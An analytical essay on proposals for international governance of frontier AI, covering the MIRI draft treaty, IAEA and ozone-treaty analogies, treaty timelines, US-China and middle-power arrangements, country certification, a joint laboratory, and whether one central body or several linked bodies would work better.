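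States would also have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But training becomes roughly three times as efficient each year, so after two years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 200 days. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, although its authors concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

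An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would monitor chips and training. In an emergency, its Director-General could change the limits immediately for up to 30 days. A state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. Once the Council approved a challenge inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours.

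The consensus rule would let the United States and China each block an inspection on its own territory, a kind of veto that the Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to prevent. To compensate, Scher and colleagues propose that both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns. A deadlock would also leave the limits in place, so neither country could legalize a banned training run by refusing to agree.

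Penalties range from extra monitoring to sanctions and the surrender of chips. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a facility, even in a country outside the agreement. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject using force against a threat that is not imminent. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text published for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law. They argue that spelling out the threat deters violators and limits abuse, but carrying it out against a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

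In the test case, the training run would almost certainly be illegal from its first day, whatever the developer's rating. Inspectors would monitor the data centre in country B, and the rival in country C would face the same ban. The agreement would therefore resolve most of the eight questions. But nobody would be allowed to finish the new model, so hospitals and banks could not use it to find their own security flaws.

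| | Finnish-Norwegian call | Singapore's convention | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | None yet | General duties, with details in later protocols | Binding limits on training and research |
| Evidence | Tests before release, shared incident reports | Tests before deployment | Chip counts, training records, intelligence, whistleblowers |
| Decision rule | Not stated | Not stated | The United States and China must agree |
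| Checking | An institution that can "enable" it | Not stated | Permanent monitoring and challenge inspections |
| Consequences | None stated | None stated | Sanctions, loss of chips, force as a last resort |
| Test case | States meet while training continues | Depends on an unwritten protocol | The run is illegal from the start |

### How far the atomic agency is a model

Støre compared the institution he wants with the IAEA, according to Anews. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the same comparison in 2023, when they proposed that an international authority inspect and restrict any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The comparison depends on several features of nuclear technology that AI shares only in part.

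*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), by Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of the research institute Chatham House, centres on the difficulty of inspecting AI. They argued that nuclear safeguards work because uranium and plutonium have physical properties that inspectors can track, and that AI has no equivalent. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure has barely changed in decades. Inspectors can count AI chips too, but the number needed for a given ability keeps falling. Model weights are even harder to track, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

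Governments also controlled nuclear technology from the start. American companies couldn't own nuclear fuel until 1964, whereas private companies own the leading AI models and most of the data centres. This difference is less serious, because a state can require licences and inspections by law.

Countries accepted IAEA inspectors in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. An AI agency would have less to offer, since anyone can already buy access to many advanced models. Haydn Belfield's answer, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is to restrict imports of advanced chips to countries whose AI rules an international agency has certified. Inspectors would count the chips, and access to them would be the reward for accepting inspection. The agency would have much less leverage over the United States and China than over countries that depend on imported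 chips.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons typically need about 90%, so inspectors can measure how close a country is to a bomb. A model that finds software flaws is equally useful to a hospital's security team and to a criminal, and inspectors cannot determine who will use it from any measurement of the model.

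Both superpowers supported the IAEA. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and the Soviet Union joined as a founding member in 1957. The Soviet Union had rejected an earlier American plan in 1946, when Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities and impose punishments that no state could veto. The IAEA had much weaker powers than Baruch had proposed, and inspections of all nuclear material in most countries came only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970.

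The nuclear precedent supports an agency that tracks chips and inspects known data centres, but it offers little support for one that decides which models are dangerous. The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent for an agency that can overrule the great powers.

### How framework conventions grow

The ozone treaties began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework convention that committed its members to research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Talks on a protocol began in December 1986, and nine months later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, its members agreed to end that use by 2000, and they later moved the date earlier.

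The treaty could grow because its members had a procedure for tightening it, regular scientific reviews, and industries that could sell substitutes. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their additional costs. By 2009, every UN member had ratified the protocol.

The UN climate convention of 1992 started in the same way but grew more slowly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for industrialised countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and is legally required to report on it but not to meet it. The convention's members never adopted a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. Global carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1990.

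Like the ozone problem, AI has few producers, which makes negotiation easier. But its economic importance is closer to that of climate change, and a developer that has to pause has no substitute to sell. A framework convention can also fail to address frontier models specifically. The Council of Europe's AI convention gave eight jurisdictions that negotiated or signed it no duty aimed specifically at general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). To avoid this, the members of Singapore's convention should agree at the start on a voting rule and a date for the first protocol.

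### How long treaties take

The table gives the time from the first formal negotiations until the treaty took effect. The last column shows how advanced AI was when talks would have had to start for a treaty negotiated at the same pace to take effect in December 2026.

| Treaty | Talks began | Took effect | Years | Equivalent starting point for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2.1 | Late 2024, just after OpenAI's first reasoning model |
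| Kyoto Protocol | August 1995 | February 2005 | 9.5 | Mid-2017, when Google researchers published the design behind today's language models |
| START I, on nuclear weapons | June 1982 | December 1994 | 12.4 | Mid-2014, before a computer beat a top professional at Go |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | April 1997 | 17.1 | Late 2009, before deep learning transformed image recognition |

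Even the fastest of these treaties would struggle to keep up with AI. In the 2.1 years the Montreal Protocol took to come into effect, the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall about tenfold. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 75-fold before the treaty took effect, though nobody knows whether the trend will last.

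Slow treaty negotiations matter less if they create a body with delegated authority to decide quickly afterwards. Governments can also apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it, as they did from 1948 with the GATT trade agreement. But neither approach helps if the treaty sets a technical limit that is out of date by the time the treaty takes effect.

### Objections and replies

A global treaty that the United States and China refuse to join would not cover most frontier developers. President Trump vowed in September not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, The Jakarta Post reports. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI argues that a crisis or near miss could change this quickly, but the two governments had still not agreed to limit training months after the Hugging Face attack, an alarming near miss. MIRI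 proposes that the two countries first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel the two governments announced in September would fit this plan.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries halted without global enforcement, developers elsewhere might reach the same point in a couple of years.

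Delay is a problem even if the great powers are willing. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right that governments shouldn't wait for a treaty, but domestic enforcement is a poor substitute for one because it doesn't reach a rival that sells only in China. Deadlines don't necessarily speed up diplomacy. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates*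 (2025). Governments had not reached one by early December.

An agency could also come to serve the companies it regulates. It would need staff who understand frontier models, and many of those people work for the leading developers. Independent evaluators, which the Finnish-Norwegian call favours, would help only if the companies did not choose and pay them. Under the MIRI draft, governments are more likely than companies to capture the agency, because the United States and China would fund it, appoint its head and hold a veto over its decisions.

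The agency's own power is another worry, especially if it tracks chips and monitors researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse such measures, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of a superintelligence. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close, but much weaker if AI remains powerful and controllable. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead offers draft treaty text for a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The project would have a monopoly on developing AI with human-level general abilities. This is meant to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, but it would also make control of the project much more valuable.

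Countries without frontier developers would face some of the restrictions but have little say in them. Under the MIRI draft, a Kenyan university with 17 H100 chips in one cluster would have to hand them over to a monitored facility. Kenya could suggest amendments, but only the United States and China could adopt them, and their changes would bind Kenya too. If Kenya did not join, the members would try to deny it advanced chips altogether.

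Proponents reply that every country shares the danger, and that members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Balakrishnan insisted that a lasting arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. Following the example of the ozone fund, the countries that host the developers could pay for testing laboratories and incident response teams elsewhere. This would also help the agency find out about dangerous systems sooner.

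## Proposals that start with a few states, and the case for several bodies

A global treaty does little until most governments have joined it. Other proposals start with fewer countries and are designed to attract the rest later. Some would begin with the United States and China, and others with middle powers, which have sizeable economies but no leading frontier developer. Some proposals would certify countries' AI rules, and others would move the most advanced development into a joint laboratory.

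| Proposal | Who must join at the least | What members gain | What holds them in | If a major developer state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China core agreement | Both governments | A limit that also binds the main rival | Fear that the other side will drop the limit too | There is no agreement |
| Middle-power coalition | Countries with 20% of world output and 20% of world population | A say in a race they can't win | Loss of trade with other members | Members put it under growing economic pressure |
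| Certification of countries | A few large markets | Trade with other certified countries | Loss of the certificate, and of that trade | Members must give up its AI or make an exception |
| Joint laboratory with a ban elsewhere | The countries that host most frontier development | A share of the research and profits | Chip controls on those who leave | The race continues outside the laboratory |

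### A core agreement between the United States and China

About two dozen laboratories in the United States and China work at the frontier, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, so the two governments could cover nearly all frontier laboratories. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one narrow limit, that a human, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

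Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend that agreement to Britain, France, Russia and the UN, and to add detailed rules for assessing and controlling risks. *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses to ban. Scher and colleagues want far stricter limits, but they too would let other states join later, in their case states with leverage over AI joining a two-member council. They argue that having fewer parties at first keeps the agreement flexible.

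*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that rivals have a selfish reason to make a deal early, because a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources is worth more to them than a 20% chance of controlling everything. If a government values a share at its square root, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.2. But a government that puts its chance of winning at 70% would demand at least 49% (0.7²). If both governments were that confident, their minimum demands would total 98%, leaving barely enough room for a deal. At 75%, each would demand at least 56%, and no division would satisfy both. The winner would also have little reason to keep its promise.

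In September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urged the US and Chinese governments to discuss the pace of development. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends starting with regular exchanges between technical experts, and adding red lines and release restrictions only after the two sides have rebuilt some trust. That order is more realistic, but it would take time. The exchanges would also need experts with some authority, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has one institution clearly in charge of evaluating frontier models.

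In the test case, a core agreement could restrain both the developer and its rival, but only if its limits covered cyber capabilities. A pact on nuclear weapons would not affect the training run. Country B would not be a party to the core agreement, though country A could order its own company to stop using the data centre in country B.

### A coalition of middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that takes effect once its members account for at least 20% of both world economic output and world population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed red lines in AI research, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and finally full economic isolation. All members would act together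 so that no one member faced retaliation alone. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, which carries the same dangers as in the MIRI draft.

The population threshold is hard to reach. The EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have about 30% of world output but only about 9% of the world's people. India alone could make up the difference. Without India, the group would need several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

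Researchers disagree about how much influence such a coalition would have. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge argues that a country's place in the AI supply chain can give it far more leverage than its diplomatic weight suggests. Leicht calls the idea that middle powers can steer frontier development in the United States and China "untenable in the world as it is today" in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He would rather middle powers worked on using AI well at home.

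Recent choices by middle powers support Leicht's argument. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain framework, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*. The EU joined in June 2026 despite France's initial opposition. That month, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). But a policy advocate quoted in the same article said some people at American AI companies wanted middle powers to act because they didn't consider the US government reliable.

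If country B belonged to the coalition, it could suspend the data centre's work, and the other members could bar the developer's products. The developer could still move the training run to its home country. According to the proposal, even complete isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries for following common standards. It would work as follows:

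1. The organisation develops minimum standards with national regulators and companies.
2. Each country licenses AI companies, large training runs (above 10^24 FLOP, for example) and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organisation checks each country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

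The organisation would examine national regulators, which would in turn examine companies. This would give foreign officials fewer chances to learn a company's secrets. Small countries without expert regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested that a few major players could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in others.

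In the strictest version, a country has to enforce the trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Governments often leave it to others to punish a violator, but under this rule they could avoid punishing one only by acting together. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key market left, others might follow.

ICAO's standards rely on similar pressure, but AI rules would be harder to enforce this way because finished software may show no trace of the model that helped write it. Trager and colleagues point to certified timber, which inspectors can follow from the forest to the shop. A car part designed with an uncertified model would be much harder to trace, so the import rule would work best for AI services sold under their own name.

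In the test case, certification would help more before the training run than during it. Country B would already ban renting computing power to unlicensed projects, which existing EU law does not do. If country A's regulator ignored the standards, the organisation could withdraw the country's certificate, but it could not order the developer to stop. If country A were the United States and had never joined, the members would have to either stop buying American AI or make an exception that defeated the scheme's purpose.

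### When joining becomes worthwhile

The coalition and the certification scheme both depend on trade, so membership becomes more attractive as they grow. Suppose there are 21 identical countries, and each earns $1 billion a year from AI-related trade with each of the other 20. Members trade only with other members, and following the safety rules costs each of them $4 billion a year. The table shows what the next country would earn, in billions of dollars.

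| Countries already in | If it joins | If it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 20 | 16 | 0 |

If n countries have already joined, joining yields n − 4 and staying out yields 20 − n. These are equal when n is 12, so a country gains by joining only when more than 60% of its trade is with members. The EU and its five partners in the earlier example, with 30% of world output, would be halfway to that threshold, and even adding the United States would leave them just short.

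This suggests that a treaty should not take effect too early. At a fifth of the trade, a new member would earn $16 billion less than it would outside, and would accept that only if it strongly feared AI. If the treaty took effect only when 14 countries had signed, each would start with 13 partners and earn $9 billion, compared with $7 billion outside. Sharing benefits would also help. If each member received research or aid worth $10 billion a year, the break-even point would fall from 12 countries to 7.

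The same arithmetic shows how a coalition could collapse. Suppose each member does $14 billion of its trade inside the coalition, and then a country that accounts for $3 billion of that amount leaves. The remaining members would then earn $7 billion by staying and $9 billion by leaving.

### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets countries share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" would do the same for AI research, without restricting anyone else. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much more restrictive body. It would be the only organisation allowed to train models using more than a set amount of computation, for which they suggested 10^24 FLOP. Member governments would require cloud providers to block larger training runs and would keep advanced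 chips from countries outside the agreement.

The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to prove them safe before building stronger ones. It would share its scientific results with every member, which would cost little once the research was done. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries first stopping large private training runs under their own laws, then turning those bans into a treaty. They say they don't address whether this is politically feasible.

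They do acknowledge other problems. A single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent ones, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Wide membership also conflicts with secrecy, so most countries might belong to the consortium without access to its most advanced research. *Taking control* (2023) would also give the consortium the job of stopping illegal development elsewhere. That would create a conflict of interest, because the only permitted developer would be policing its potential competitors.

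Middle powers could build a laboratory without the United States or China, but estimates of what it would take vary enormously. The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* cites more than €20 billion of planned European computing capacity and says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to American companies. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. He likes the idea but doubts it will happen, because governments would have to borrow for a venture that has no business case and that the United States could obstruct.

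In the test case, MAGIC would make the developer's training run illegal from the start, and the consortium would decide whether to attempt a similar one. If the laboratory were created without the ban, the developer and its rival could continue, and the laboratory might become a third competitor.

### One central body or several

These proposals would add to the UN bodies, national institutes and smaller groups that already deal with AI. Scholars call such a network of overlapping institutions a regime complex. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of other fields to ask whether a single organisation would do better.

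A central body can have more authority. The World Trade Organization is so influential that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate bodies can work against one another. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, while climate negotiators were trying to cut emissions. Governments didn't agree to correct this until 2016. Having many bodies is also expensive for poor countries, which can't send specialists to every meeting.

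The argument for several bodies is partly that smaller groups can agree faster. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38%. The later talks also covered much more than tariffs, so the number of parties was not the only reason they took longer. Large groups can sometimes be quick. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention on aviation in about a month in 1944.

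A central body can also become rigid. Companies have only one organisation to lobby, and its failure could discredit later attempts. But having several bodies doesn't necessarily prevent capture, because powerful companies and governments can afford to attend all of them. Cihon and colleagues suggest regular renegotiation and expiry dates to keep any institution adaptable. They also warn that strict duties discourage countries from joining. Negotiators weakened the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could take part.

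Having several bodies also allows forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it best. Rich countries moved rules on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite objections from developing countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic to get a ban after talks in an existing forum had disappointed them. In the test case, forum shopping would probably help country A to delay, because it could keep proposing talks elsewhere while its developer went on training.

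Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could be better than several if it was well designed, but worse if it was designed badly. They recommended watching whether existing bodies learned to coordinate before replacing them.

### Could linked bodies reach the same decision?

Separate bodies could coordinate by accepting one another's certificates, using common tests and agreeing on emergency contacts. International networks of accreditation bodies already let countries trust each other's laboratories and inspectors, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that governments would have to extend these networks to AI.

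National laws don't have to be identical for this to work. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal, cites the organisation's anti-bribery convention, which allows different laws as long as they produce comparable results. Its members approve assessments of each country by "consensus minus one", so a country can't block criticism of itself.

But AI rules currently differ in ways that make recognition difficult. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that almost all of the jurisdictions cover the same subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Only the EU and South Korea both define the models they cover and set a numerical trigger. A certificate from one country may therefore cover different models from a certificate in another.

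Linked regulators can act within days of each other without a central order, as they did in aviation after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The United States, which had certified the aircraft, acted last, on 13 March, under growing pressure from the others. The regulators were much less consistent about ending the restriction. The United States lifted it in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

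Frontier AI would be harder, because everyone can see an accident but not a developer's internal rating. Common tests could give all the regulators the same score, but the regulators might still accept different levels of risk. Mutual recognition could make matters worse. Developers would seek approval from the most lenient regulator if every country had to accept it, and a country could hold back a competitor if all the others had to enforce its restrictions. As a compromise, one regulator's restriction could apply everywhere for a few weeks, then lapse unless the others confirmed it.

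Emergency contacts are the easiest link to create, as the planned US-China incident channel suggests. A contact can pass on a warning within minutes, but in the test case the official who received it might have no power over the training run.

### Who gets a say

Every small group leaves out most of the people its decisions affect. IPS Journal criticizes the Security Council's September meeting on AI because, apart from representatives of member states, the speakers included no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society.

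Developing countries also have an economic reason to be wary of safety rules. A limit on training compute or a ban on chip exports can stop newcomers from catching up while established companies keep selling the models they already have. Most leaders in these countries put economic growth first and face pressure to side with one of the competing blocs, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *How leaders in the Global South can devise AI regulation*. Even if the danger is real, a rule that preserves the current order would be unfair to countries that did little to create it.

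Supporters of small groups reply that such groups can expand later, as trade negotiations did between 1947 and the 1980s. The Financial Action Task Force, whose standards spread far beyond its founders, is a more useful comparison. Trager and colleagues report that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they caution that its effect on money laundering is hard to measure. But far more jurisdictions took on the duty to follow the rules than gained influence over them. The organisation grew from 16 members to about 40 by 2023, while more than 200 jurisdictions had committed to its standards.

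A small AI group could give outsiders a say from the beginning. Trager and colleagues want the governing board to include civil society and countries without frontier developers. One model they describe is the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic members equal voting power. The founders could also specify in the first agreement how new members would get votes. Countries outside the group have more reason to trust a written right than a promise to expand the group later, when the founders may need them less.
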